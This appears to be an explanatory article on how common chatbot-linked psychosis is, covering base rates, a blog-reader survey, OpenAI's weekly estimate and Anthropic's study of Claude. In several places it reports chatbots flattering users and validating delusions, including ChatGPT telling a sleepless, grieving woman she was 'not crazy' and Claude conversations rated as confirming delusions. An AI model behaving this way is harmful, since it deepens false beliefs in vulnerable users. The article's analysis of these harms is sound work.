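# How common is chatbot-linked psychosis? The estimates and what they measure

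## What is being counted, and how common psychosis is anyway

AI psychosis is an informal name for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in connection with the use of a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Journalists began reporting many such cases in the spring of 2025. Since then, bloggers, hospital researchers and AI companies have tried to estimate how many there are. Their estimates vary widely, and much of the difference comes from what each of them counted.

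### Psychosis, delusion and mania

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses contact with reality, typically with delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that are not there) or disordered thought. A delusion is a fixed false belief that a person holds despite contrary evidence and that their culture does not share. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults said they believe AI systems are already conscious. Because so many people share this belief, holding it does not by itself make someone deluded, and a count that treated it as a delusion would include tens of millions of people.

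Mania is a period of abnormally high energy, little sleep and often grandiose ideas. It can occur with or without psychosis. In *Lifetime and point prevalence of psychotic symptoms in adults with bipolar disorders*, Aminoff, Onyeka and colleagues (2022) reviewed 54 studies of people with bipolar disorder, the illness in which mania recurs, and found that delusions and hallucinations were common.

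No diagnostic manual lists AI psychosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, call it a provisional label that does not match any existing diagnosis. The term also fits the cases only loosely, since most involve delusions but few involve hallucinations or disordered thought. According to Au Yeung and colleagues, people may already be using it for mania without psychotic symptoms, and for an emotional dependence on a chatbot that looks more like an addiction.

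In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* suggesting that chatbots might set off delusions in people prone to them, partly because the conversation feels real while the user knows that the other party is a machine. His examples were imaginary, and Dolan recounts in *ChatGPT psychosis?* (2025) that nobody had verified a case at the time. A run of press stories followed in May and June 2025, including Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025) and pieces in *Rolling Stone* and *The New York Times*. Some of the people in these stories believed that the chatbot was a divine guide, and others believed that it had come alive. By the time Østergaard published a second editorial that summer, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), users, relatives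 and reporters had been writing to him with similar accounts.

### Cause, worsening and coincidence

Suppose a hospital admits a man with delusions who has spent weeks talking to a chatbot. The chatbot may have caused an illness he would not otherwise have had, or worsened one he already had. Or he may have been falling ill anyway and happened to use a chatbot, as hundreds of millions of people do.

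John Torous, a psychiatrist who treats psychosis in Boston, gives examples of each in Harvard University's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). One person is developing schizophrenia, grows suspicious of everything and decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers. The schizophrenia would probably develop without the chatbot. Another person has a long-standing illness under good control, starts a make-believe romance with a chatbot, stays up all night with it, stops seeing people and deteriorates. The chatbot has done harm, but it did not cause the illness. It would be the cause only if someone who was unlikely to fall ill started using a chatbot and then fell ill because of it, and Torous thinks such cases are very rare.

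Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, uses the terms "AI-induced" for illness that a chatbot causes, "AI-exacerbated" for illness that it worsens, and "AI-associated" for any psychosis that appears alongside chatbot use, whatever the reason. In an August 2025 television interview with Yang and Young, *What to know about AI psychosis*, he said he saw evidence that chatbots both cause and worsen illness, and that they probably worsen it much more often than they cause it.

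Real patients are harder to classify than these examples suggest. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. She was taking a prescription stimulant and had a sleep deficit of about 36 hours after being on call when she began asking ChatGPT whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left a digital version of himself for her to find. ChatGPT warned her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. She kept asking through a second sleepless night, and it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him. Her doctors concluded from the chat logs that the chatbot had helped to form the delusion, whereas a television does not help to form a patient's belief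 that the newsreader is addressing him.

Three months later the delusion came back. She had stopped taking her antipsychotic, resumed the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling, and this time the belief arose largely without encouragement from the chatbot. Pierre and colleagues say the second episode supports the possibility that the chatbot's role is "more coincidental than causal". Even with extensive logs and two admissions to study, they do not settle how much of her illness the chatbot accounts for. Most of the counts are based on far less information about each person.

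Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that cause runs the other way, and that people who are already vulnerable, or already unwell without knowing it, use chatbots more intensively. Heavy use and psychosis would then occur together even if the use did not contribute to it.

### New cases, existing cases and the choice of denominator

Epidemiologists measure how common an illness is in two main ways. Incidence is the number of new cases in a population over a given period. Prevalence is the share of a population that has the illness at a given time, or at any point during a given period.

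In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 40 have a psychotic disorder on 1 January, and 3 more fall ill for the first time during the year. The incidence is 3 per 10,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year), or 30 per 100,000. The prevalence on 1 January is 40 in 10,000, or 4 per 1,000. The 12-month prevalence is 43 in 10,000, because it also includes the new patients.

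Now suppose that 2,000 of these adults use a chatbot, 100 of them for hours every day, and that one of the 3 new patients is among those 100. That patient is 1 in 10,000 adults, 1 in 2,000 users, 1 in 100 heavy users, and a third of the year's new cases. All four figures are correct, but a headline writer could make the town look safe or alarming by choosing which one to use.

The period a figure covers matters as much as its denominator. Someone who is unwell all year appears in all 52 weekly counts, so adding those counts up would include that person 52 times. This is one reason why OpenAI's 0.07%, a share of users in a given week, can't be directly compared with the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 people a year.

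### How many people fall ill anyway

The best general figure for new cases comes from Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*. They searched for every study published in those years that counted first episodes of psychotic disorder among adults aged 18 to 64, and found 177. They pooled 44 estimates for psychotic disorders of all kinds and got 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years (95% interval 22.0 to 31.7), or about 1 adult in 3,800 each year.

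The pooled rate is less certain than its interval implies. Individual estimates ranged from 6.3 per 100,000 in Santiago, Spain, to 90.0 in a study from the United States. Some of that spread is real, since men, young adults and ethnic minorities fall ill more often, but some comes from how researchers look for patients. For psychoses not tied to mood disorders, studies that counted people arriving at a psychiatric service gave a pooled rate of 17.4, while studies that used population-wide health care registers gave 90.9. Nearly four fifths of the 177 studies came from Europe, so the pooled rate is an unreliable guide to the rate among chatbot users worldwide.

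For people who are ill at any one time, Moreno-Küstner, Martín and Pastor (2018), in *Prevalence of psychotic disorders and its association with methodological issues*, gathered 101 estimates from 73 articles. The median was 3.89 per 1,000 at a single point in time, 4.03 over twelve months and 7.49 over a lifetime. The point figure is about 1 person in 257, and nearly fifteen times the number who fall ill in a year, as one would expect of illnesses that often last or return. (The two reviews cover somewhat different sets of diagnoses, so the ratio is rough.)

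These rates show how much psychosis to expect among chatbot users if chatbots had no effect whatever. In 2025 OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. At the pooled rate, 800 million × 26.6 / 100,000 comes to about 213,000 people developing a psychotic disorder in a year, or about 4,100 a week. Other rates from Jongsma and colleagues give other answers:

| Rate applied to 800 million users | New cases per 100,000 a year | Expected in a year | Expected in a week |
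|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all studies | 26.6 | 213,000 | 4,100 |
| Lowest single estimate (Santiago) | 6.3 | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Highest single estimate (United States) | 90.0 | 720,000 | 13,800 |
| Ages 18 to 24, six-country study | 44.2 | 354,000 | 6,800 |

On top of the new cases, about 3.1 million users would be ill at any given moment, by the figures of Moreno-Küstner and colleagues.

The calculation assumes that ChatGPT users develop psychosis at the same rate as the adults in the studies, which may not be true. The last row of the table is there because psychosis usually begins in adolescence or early adulthood, which are also the ages of heaviest generative AI use, according to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. A young user base raises the expected number. Use by children and by people over 64, whom the incidence studies left out, probably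 lowers it, but none of these differences brings it close to zero.

It would not be surprising if some of these patients had delusions about the chatbot itself. The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that people with psychosis have been working the technology of their day into their delusions for more than a century. If only 1 in 100 of the 213,000 worked ChatGPT into theirs, there would be about 2,100 new cases a year, far more than journalists have described.

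### Masley's argument from base rates

The writer Andy Masley argued early on that chatbot-linked delusions could be coincidental. In *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, Masley (2025) was responding to a newsletter headline claiming that tens of thousands of people now believed ChatGPT was God. He first estimated how many people are prone to religious delusions. About 24 million people have schizophrenia, and in a study he found, 25% to 39% of patients had religious delusions. About 40 million have bipolar disorder, for which the share was 15% to 22%. The total is 12 to 18 million people. Masley used the upper figure to allow for disorders he had left out, which works out to 1 person in 444 in a world population of 8 billion.

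A billion people used chatbots every week, by his figure, so about 2.25 million of them, or 1 in 444, should be prone to religious delusions. He then assumed from the headline that 10,000 people believed a chatbot was God, which is 1 user in 100,000. He argued that this was unsurprising given the higher rate of proneness to religious delusions, and that nobody would write an article about the thousands of YouTube users who presumably think God is speaking to them through recommended videos. He attributed the sudden growth of the stories in April and May 2025 to a doubling of ChatGPT's weekly users at around that time, which would also double the number of delusional users.

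Masley acknowledges that these are rough guesses from flimsy data, but the argument's weakness lies elsewhere. With 12 million prone people instead of 18 million, the 1 in 444 becomes 1 in 667. With 50,000 believers instead of 10,000, the 1 in 100,000 becomes 1 in 20,000. Even with both changes, there are still many times more vulnerable users than reported believers.

The comparison shows that coincidence could account for the reports, but gives no reason to think that it does. On Masley's numbers, about 1 in 225 of the prone users had come to believe that a chatbot was God. Nobody knows what that fraction would have been with less agreeable chatbots. It might have been the same, or close to zero. His pool also consists of people who already have schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, the group in which one would look for illness that a chatbot had made worse. The arithmetic would be the same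 whether a chatbot had pushed all 10,000 from a manageable condition into a crisis or had merely become the subject of their existing illness.

If chatbots raised the rate of new psychotic illness among users by a tenth, about 21,000 more of ChatGPT's 800 million users would become ill each year. That would be a serious public health problem, but newspapers would still have carried only a few dozen stories. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that dramatic cases are more likely to reach journalists and medical journals, and that data are lacking on the many people who use chatbots intensively without apparent harm. Press reports are therefore poor evidence of whether the effect is large or small.

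The point about user growth has a similar gap. In spring 2025, OpenAI also updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and critics called the new version overly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update and the growth in users came within weeks of each other, so the timing of the stories cannot separate their effects.

The comparison with YouTube is even weaker, because a video can't respond to what a viewer says. Masley replies that users have to push ChatGPT hard before it will endorse delusional ideas, and that anyone who does so has already lost touch with reality. The 26-year-old in San Francisco partly fits this description. She did push, and the chatbot didn't agree with her at first. But she was exhausted and grieving, had no recorded history of psychotic illness, and got the chatbot to agree within a night.

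In Harvard University's interview, Torous said he had expected a wave of patients after reading about AI psychosis, but it never came. That is some evidence against a very large effect, but little evidence either way about a modest one. At the pooled rate, a psychiatric service covering 300,000 adults should see about 80 new psychotic illnesses a year, and chance alone would typically move that total up or down by about nine. If chatbots added one case per 100,000 adults a year, the service would get three more patients. Staff could not detect this increase from the total, so they would have to ask each patient about chatbots and then judge what part the chatbot had played.

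Østergaard, who first raised the possibility, has said he is personally "quite certain" of a causal link. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he adds that his opinion is uninteresting until somebody tests it.

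## A survey of blog readers about people they know

The estimate of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 people a year comes from a survey that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, ran among readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in the summer of 2025. In his post *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he described the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate. At the time, he knew of no other attempt to study the condition.

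### From 77 reports to 1 in 10,000

Alexander kept the subject of his survey secret because people who have watched a friend lose touch with reality over a chatbot are more likely than others to click on a survey about it. In an open thread on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that he wanted to know how common a certain thing was, and asked readers to decide whether to take part before finding out what it was. Anyone who clicked the link had to answer, even if the subject had nothing to do with them, and had to keep the subject secret. Alexander relied on readers to follow these rules and conceded that selection bias was still possible. He got 4,156 responses.

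The main question was whether anyone "close to you" had shown signs of AI psychosis. The phrase covered the respondents themselves, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. Of the respondents, 98.1% answered no and 1.7%, or about 70 people, answered yes. A few of those who answered yes knew of more than one case, which brought the total to 77 cases.

To turn the 77 cases into a rate, Alexander estimated how many people the respondents were answering for. He assumed that each had 50 relatives and co-workers on average, in addition to the 100 friends, for a total of 150. The 4,156 respondents were therefore answering for 623,400 people, which gives a rate of about 1 in 8,000. He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 and, because chatbots had been popular for only "a year or so", treated it as an approximate yearly incidence.

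### What the Michaels can and can't check

Asking people about their acquaintances is an established way to count groups that ordinary surveys miss. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that epidemiologists call this the network scale-up method. For example, if the people in a representative sample know 100,000 others between them, and 500 of those inject drugs, the estimate is that about 0.5% of the population does. *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method* (Laga, Bao and Niu, 2020) lists sex workers, drug users and children taken to hospital after choking among the groups counted this way.

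Nobody knows offhand how many people they know. When the method's inventors first used it, to estimate deaths in the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, they suggested using an average from earlier research, according to Lubbers, Völker and Bojanowski (2026), in *From hidden populations to social structure*. Later researchers also asked about groups whose size they already knew. Maltiel, Raftery and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating population size using the network scale up method*, give "people named Michael" as an example of a specific group to ask about. If respondents know 1.8 Michaels each on average, and 1.3% of the population is called Michael, then they know about 1.8 / 0.013 = 138 people each on average.

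Alexander ran such a check by asking how many people close to the respondents had an identical twin and how many were called Michael. Assuming 150 contacts per respondent, the answers implied that 0.3% of people have an identical twin, against a true figure of 0.4%, and that 1.2% are called Michael, against 1.3% in the United States. The match surprised him. To reproduce the true figures exactly, each respondent would need about 138 contacts based on the Michael question, or about 112 based on the twin question. Using those numbers instead of 150 would change the estimated rate of AI psychosis only to 1 in 7,500 or 1 in 6,000, respectively.

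That answers a common complaint in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, that hardly anyone has 100 close friends. If respondents had been thinking of 23 people, or of 345, they would have reported a different number of Michaels. Several readers made the better objection that they knew the names of 100 people but would notice psychosis in only perhaps 30 or 40 of them. One reader couldn't say anything about the past year for half of their 100 closest friends.

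The check using the name Michael suggests that Alexander's guess about the size of people's networks was reasonable, but it can't show how much of the psychosis in those networks anyone noticed. A first name is one of the easiest things to know about someone, and researchers prefer first names for that reason. Lubbers and colleagues explain that names reduce transmission bias, the error that arises when respondents don't know that an acquaintance belongs to the group in question. Stigma makes this error worse. In a Brazilian study they describe, people who used drugs told other users about their drug use far more often than they told non-users.

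A harder test would use something that friends can miss. Readers suggested strokes, car accidents, hoarding, and psychosis unrelated to chatbots. The last seems best, because its incidence is roughly known and friends would find it about as hard to spot as chatbot-linked psychosis. At the pooled rate of 26.6 per 100,000, about 166 of Alexander's 623,400 people should have developed a psychotic illness in a year. If respondents had reported only 80, he could have concluded that they were missing about half.

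The survey was also less thorough than is standard in the field. The method's inventors recommend using at least 20 groups of known size, and Alexander used two. Later researchers favour names shared by 0.1% to 0.2% of people, because respondents forget some members of larger groups, and Michael is far more common. Most importantly, the method needs a representative sample of the population, and the readers of one blog are not representative.

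### Sorting the cases

Alexander also asked respondents to describe the people they had in mind, and 66 of the descriptions were clear enough for him to classify.

| Alexander's category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Not really psychotic, such as people treating a chatbot as a romantic partner | 6 |
| Already psychotic before using AI: a diagnosis of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or another psychotic illness | 19 |
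| Not previously psychotic, but with a major risk factor, such as drugs that can induce psychosis, an obsession with conspiracy theories, or post-traumatic stress disorder | 19 |
| No known risk factor, and now merely eccentric | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and now fully psychotic | 6 |

He set the first six aside. Of the remaining 60, only the last six fitted what he called the nightmare scenario. He therefore took a tenth of 1 in 10,000 to get his strict rate of 1 in 100,000 people a year.

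The loose rate covers more than new cases of psychosis. Alexander calculated it from all 77 reports, including the six people he judged not to be psychotic. It also includes people who were already ill, whom a chatbot may have made worse, and the 16 eccentrics, who had become absorbed in crystals or amateur mathematics, or believed that the AI had "awoken", but otherwise remained mostly normal. Only the 19 people with risk factors and the six without risk factors could be new psychotic illnesses. They are 25 of the 60, which by his method would come to about 1 in 19,000 people a year. The survey's figure for new illness could be lower, because he doesn't say how many of the 19 became fully psychotic.

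The strict rate has the opposite problem, because it depends on what respondents happened to know and mention. Alexander put a case in the last group if the description contained no earlier history or worrying behaviour. If a friend had reported the 26-year-old in San Francisco who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother, the friend might have mentioned her prescription stimulant, which would have put her in the group with risk factors. If the friend didn't know about the stimulant, she would have been one of the six cases in the last group. Moving two of those six to another group would cut the strict rate by a third.

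Alexander's explanation of how chatbots could feed delusions corresponds to these groups. He thinks that most people stay sane partly by believing what those around them believe, and he compares heavy chatbot use to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which an isolated person adopts the delusion of someone they live with. In his account, the user suggests an odd idea, the chatbot returns a slightly stronger version, and the exchange repeats until no doubt is left. Most such people become more eccentric. In a few who are predisposed, the new belief causes excitement and lost sleep, which bring on more delusions and finally a full psychotic episode.

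### How far chance alone could move the figures

Alexander published no margins of error, but they can be calculated from his counts. If the 77 cases were independent of one another, the 95% interval for the loose rate would run from about 1 in 6,500 to 1 in 10,000, so chance is a minor concern for that figure.

Sampling error matters much more for the strict rate. Finding 6 cases in 60 is compatible with a true share from about 4.7% to 20%. Multiplying these shares by 1 in 8,000 gives a strict rate between roughly 1 in 170,000 and 1 in 40,000. This range is too narrow because it treats the 1 in 8,000 as exact and ignores bias.

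The next table, also calculated from Alexander's counts, shows how changing one of his assumptions affects the rates. The strict rate is a tenth of the loose rate throughout.

| Assumption | Loose rate | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|
| 150 contacts, every case noticed, one year | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 75 contacts | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 300 contacts | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 150 contacts, half of cases noticed | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
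| 30 contacts, as some readers suggested | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Cases built up over two years | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 160,000 |

Halving the number of contacts has the same effect as halving the share of cases that friends notice. The count of Michaels makes it unlikely that the second and third rows are right about how many people respondents know, but it doesn't help rule out the fourth or fifth.

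### Alexander's replies and his readers' objections

Alexander accepted that friends would miss some cases, and said his figure should be taken as the incidence of psychosis severe enough for friends to notice. This is a fair answer for the strict rate. A psychologist among the commenters noted that people developing schizophrenia stop washing, stop turning up for work and lose interest in things they used to care about, so people who know them can generally tell that something is very wrong. The answer works less well for the loose rate, because someone can discuss a private theory of physics with a chatbot for a long time without telling friends.

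Isolation makes the undercount worse, because someone who talks mostly to a chatbot may well have few friends and so appear on few people's lists of friends. Twins and people named Michael are no more isolated than anyone else, so the check would not detect this.

The count may also be too high. Many people with delusions talk about them to anyone who will listen, and dramatic stories, such as one about a man who married his chatbot, spread widely. Respondents may therefore have counted a case among their 150 closest contacts when they had only heard about it from somebody else. One reader observed that 1.7% is below the roughly 4% of people who, by a rule of thumb, will give an absurd answer to any poll. Another replied that the written descriptions don't look invented. The descriptions are better evidence than the rule of thumb, since making up a friend's breakdown takes more effort than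 ticking a box. Still, if only 1 respondent in 200 had invented a case, about 21 of the 77 would be false and the loose rate would fall to 1 in 11,000.

Alexander replied that double counting from overlapping social circles was unlikely to matter much, because his readers live all over the world. A reader then reported that he and a friend had independently submitted the same case. Other commenters pointed out that this needn't bias the estimate, because two friends who share a psychotic acquaintance also share many healthy ones, and the survey counts all of them twice. But overlap does mean that the 77 reports describe fewer than 77 people, so the true margins of error are wider than those above.

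He thought his readers' unusual traits were "a wash". They use AI more than most people and are more open to speculative ideas, which might put them at risk, but they are also richer, better educated and less inclined to think of a chatbot as infallible. He expected their friends and relatives to be more ordinary. The survey can't test these guesses. He found no difference between Americans and everyone else, but with 77 cases across the two groups, he could have detected only a large one.

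Nearly all the diagnoses are second-hand. A lay person judged that someone they knew had AI psychosis and wrote a short description, which Alexander classified without meeting the patient. The question also invited people to report themselves, but one commenter who looked through the cases couldn't find anyone who had. That is unsurprising even if the estimate of 1 in 8,000 is correct, because a group of 4,156 people would be expected to include only about half a case.

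Alexander's yearly rate is uncertain because it depends on when the cases began. Respondents said whether someone had ever shown signs of AI psychosis, and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022, nearly three years before the survey. If the cases accumulated steadily over that time, the yearly rate is about a third of what he calculated. But if most of them began in the spring of 2025, when the press reports did, the rate at the time of the survey was higher than his.

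His denominator is everyone the respondents know, including people who have never used a chatbot. One reader said none of their friends had used one. If half of the 623,400 contacts were users, the loose rate would be about 1 in 4,000 users, and it would be higher among heavy users.

Finally, the survey had no comparison group. The six people who became psychotic with no known risk factor are few compared with the roughly 166 who would be expected to fall ill anyway, many of whom would have been using chatbots by 2025. Several readers asked how many such cases would occur by coincidence, but the survey provides no way to estimate this.

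Alexander put the responses online, except those from the few people who had not agreed to publication, and invited others to check his work. One reader urged him to repeat the question every year, since a trend might be more informative than a single figure. Many of the biases would be similar each time and would largely cancel out when comparing years. But public awareness would change, and people who have read about AI psychosis are more likely to recognise it in a friend, or to think they do.

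## Company estimates from chatbot conversations

An AI company can search what its users type, so it may find signs of illness that their friends don't notice. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published estimates based on such searches. OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and Anthropic estimated how often its chatbot, Claude, encourages false beliefs.

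### OpenAI's 0.07%

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, a post about changes to how ChatGPT answers people in distress. The post estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania.

The post does not give a number of people. Journalists estimated 560,000 by taking 0.07% of the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently announced. That number appears in a *New York Times* report excerpted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, and many later articles repeat it. Some coverage also dropped the word "possible". For instance, Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania.

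The two percentages suggest that most of the messages these users sent that week showed none of the signs. If they sent as many messages as other users, about one in seven showed the signs. If they sent five times as many, about one in 35 did. Both ratios are approximate because OpenAI rounded the 0.01% heavily.

### What OpenAI disclosed about its method

The *New York Times* reported that a team under Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, analysed a statistical sample of conversations after the company released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's post doesn't give the sample size or the number of worrying messages needed for a user to be counted.

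OpenAI decides what counts as a sign using what it calls a taxonomy, a detailed guide to the features of sensitive conversations. The mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania as well as "less severe signals, such as isolated delusions". OpenAI doesn't say whether the 0.07% includes users with one isolated delusion and no other symptoms. Including them could change the figure a great deal, since among the people with no known risk factor in Alexander's survey, those who were merely eccentric far outnumbered those who were fully psychotic.

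*AI Craziness Notes*, a post by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, relays Adele Lopez's view that most cases of people becoming devoted to a chatbot persona do not involve psychosis. OpenAI has separate categories for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, each with an estimated 0.15% of weekly users. One user can fall into several categories, so adding up the percentages would count some people more than once.

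An investigation by *The Observer*, republished as Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), found that the members of the eight-person council that advises OpenAI on well-being do not know how the company arrived at the figure. One member told the newspaper that "a couple of things" were opaque.

OpenAI called its analysis initial and said the numbers might change materially as its methods improve. It also warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change the estimate because such conversations are so rare. It has since told *The Observer* that the estimates "come with uncertainty".

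The post also includes a rate of agreement between clinicians, 71% to 77%, on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. This doesn't measure the detector's accuracy, because the clinicians weren't judging whether users were ill. The advertised improvements of 65% to 80% are reductions in unsatisfactory replies and don't measure how many users became unwell.

### How false alarms can inflate a rare condition

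A detector's precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and its recall is the share of real cases that it flags. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

If 0.01% of users are ill, a million users would include 100 real cases. Suppose a detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, or about 1,000 people. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 people it flags, or 8%, are ill. Counting every flagged person as a case would give a rate of 0.11%, eleven times the true rate.

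OpenAI's post gives no precision or recall for its own detector, and doesn't say whether the company corrected the 0.07% for false alarms. It could have done so, for example by having clinicians check a sample of the flagged conversations. Without that information, many different true rates fit the published one. Each row of this table describes an invented detector that would flag 700 users in a million, or 0.07%:

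| True share of users with signs | Share of them caught | Share of other users wrongly flagged | Flagged users who really have signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 90% | 0.052% | 26% |
| 0.07% | 70% | 0.021% | 70% |
| 0.30% | 20% | 0.010% | 86% |

In the first row, the detector flags 180 of the 200 real cases and wrongly flags another 520 people, so the true rate is less than a third of the measured rate. In the last row, it misses most of the real cases, and the true rate is more than four times the measured rate.

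If OpenAI published its detector's recall *r* and the share of other users it wrongly flags, *f*, anyone could calculate the true rate from the measured rate *m* as (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). A very small *f* is enough to spoil the estimate. If *f* were 0.07%, the detector would correctly classify 99.93% of healthy users, but it would still produce OpenAI's entire figure if nobody were ill.

### Mowshowitz's objection that the figure is too low

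Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought OpenAI's 0.07% figure was too low. In *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, written in the week of OpenAI's announcement, he said he had hoped for a usable estimate of psychosis and mania caused by chatbots, but that 0.07% was at most a tenth of the rate of these conditions in the general population. He suggested that the detection tools might be poor, that most people with psychosis or mania might not show it in their messages, or, less probably, that such people might be much less likely to use ChatGPT.

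His comparison only works with prevalence, although he used the word "incidence". About 0.39% of adults have a psychotic illness at any one time, which is between five and six times OpenAI's figure, whereas the yearly rate of new cases, about 0.027%, is below it. Including bipolar disorder would widen the gap. But OpenAI was looking for signs of an emergency, which are rarer than diagnoses because most people with bipolar disorder are not manic in a given week and many people with schizophrenia take medication that controls their symptoms.

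Mowshowitz is still probably right that the detector misses most users with a psychotic disorder. If ChatGPT's users resemble other adults, about 3,900 in every million would have one, and OpenAI flagged 700 per million. But many of those 700 may not have a psychotic disorder. The detector in the first row of the table would find fewer than 5% of the 3,900 people who do, and three quarters of the people it flagged would be false positives.

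OpenAI's count of 560,000 includes anyone who shows the signs, whatever the cause, so it is not the number of people ChatGPT has made ill. By his arithmetic, 3.1 million users would be ill anyway. If about 18% of them typed something that revealed it, they would account for all 560,000.

### From a week to a year

The share of users OpenAI's detector flags over a year depends on how often it flags the same people. If it flagged the same 560,000 people every week, the yearly share would be 0.07%, the same as the weekly share. Multiplying the weekly share by 52, which gives 3.6% of users or about 29 million people, would be correct only if the detector flagged entirely different people every week.

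The yearly share of users who show signs depends on how many weeks the average flagged user shows them. If the group of users is stable, the yearly share is 3.6% divided by that number, or about 0.9% if the average is four weeks and 0.14% if it is 26. OpenAI has not published the average. Even a correct yearly share would include people who fell ill before the year began, so it would not be an incidence.

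False alarms make the problem worse, because they may well involve different people each week, while the same ill users are flagged repeatedly. The first detector in the table wrongly flags 520 healthy users in a million each week. If they were always new people, it would flag about 27,000 healthy users over a year, along with 200 people who were really ill.

OpenAI's weekly figure of about 1 user in 1,400 is higher than even the loose yearly estimate of 1 person in 10,000 that Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten, but both could be right. Alexander asked only about cases that people linked to AI. OpenAI counted possible signs of illness from any cause, including illnesses that began years earlier, and only among ChatGPT users.

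### Adler's call for regular figures

A day after OpenAI's announcement, *The New York Times* published an essay by Steven Adler, who had led product safety at the company in 2021 and left in late 2024. OpenAI had recently said that it had mitigated ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults, and Adler wanted proof that the problems had been mitigated. In the essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*, he called the new statistics a small step and objected that OpenAI had left out the historical comparisons that would show whether matters had improved. He proposed regular reports, perhaps quarterly, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems.

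He had already warned, in a passage Raicu quotes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. OpenAI's post partly fits that description, since the company used the subtitle to advertise the improvement in ChatGPT's replies. But it also volunteered a percentage that was bound to produce alarming headlines.

The missing comparison matters because press reports of chatbot-linked delusions multiplied in the spring of 2025, when many people were talking to the flattering version of GPT-4o. Heidecke's team took its sample after GPT-5 came out. Before that, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* report reprinted in *Khaleej Times*. The 0.07% therefore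 can't show whether signs of psychosis were more common that spring.

OpenAI cautions that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones, because its tools keep changing. It could avoid this problem by running one unchanged detector on conversations from different months. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), dated 27 February, reported more than 900 million weekly users and described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but it did not update the 0.07% estimate. Applying the old percentage to 900 million users would give 630,000 people. The increase from the earlier figure would reflect only the growth in users, and the calculation would assume that neither the users nor the chatbot had changed since the autumn.

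### Anthropic's study of Claude

Anthropic's researchers published far more about their method, but they measured something different, which they call disempowerment. This is when a chatbot leads people to believe false things, to make value judgements that are not really their own, or to act against their values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The part closest to AI psychosis is "reality distortion potential", a conversation's potential to distort what the user believes about the world.

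They rated this potential on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, Claude gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings. The rating is mild if Claude lets a small factual error pass and moderate if, for example, it validates a questionable belief. The rating is severe if Claude confirms a user's delusional belief, such as that the government is plotting against them, or provides fabricated information.

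A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest. It rated 0.076% of all conversations, or roughly 1,140 of the 1.5 million, as having severe reality distortion potential.

Opus also checked conversations with moderate or severe potential for signs that the distortion had become "actualised", such as the user acting on a false belief. It found actualised distortion in about 720 conversations, or 0.048% of the total (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%). Some of these may have had only moderate potential, so we can't conclude that 63% of the severe conversations did actual damage.

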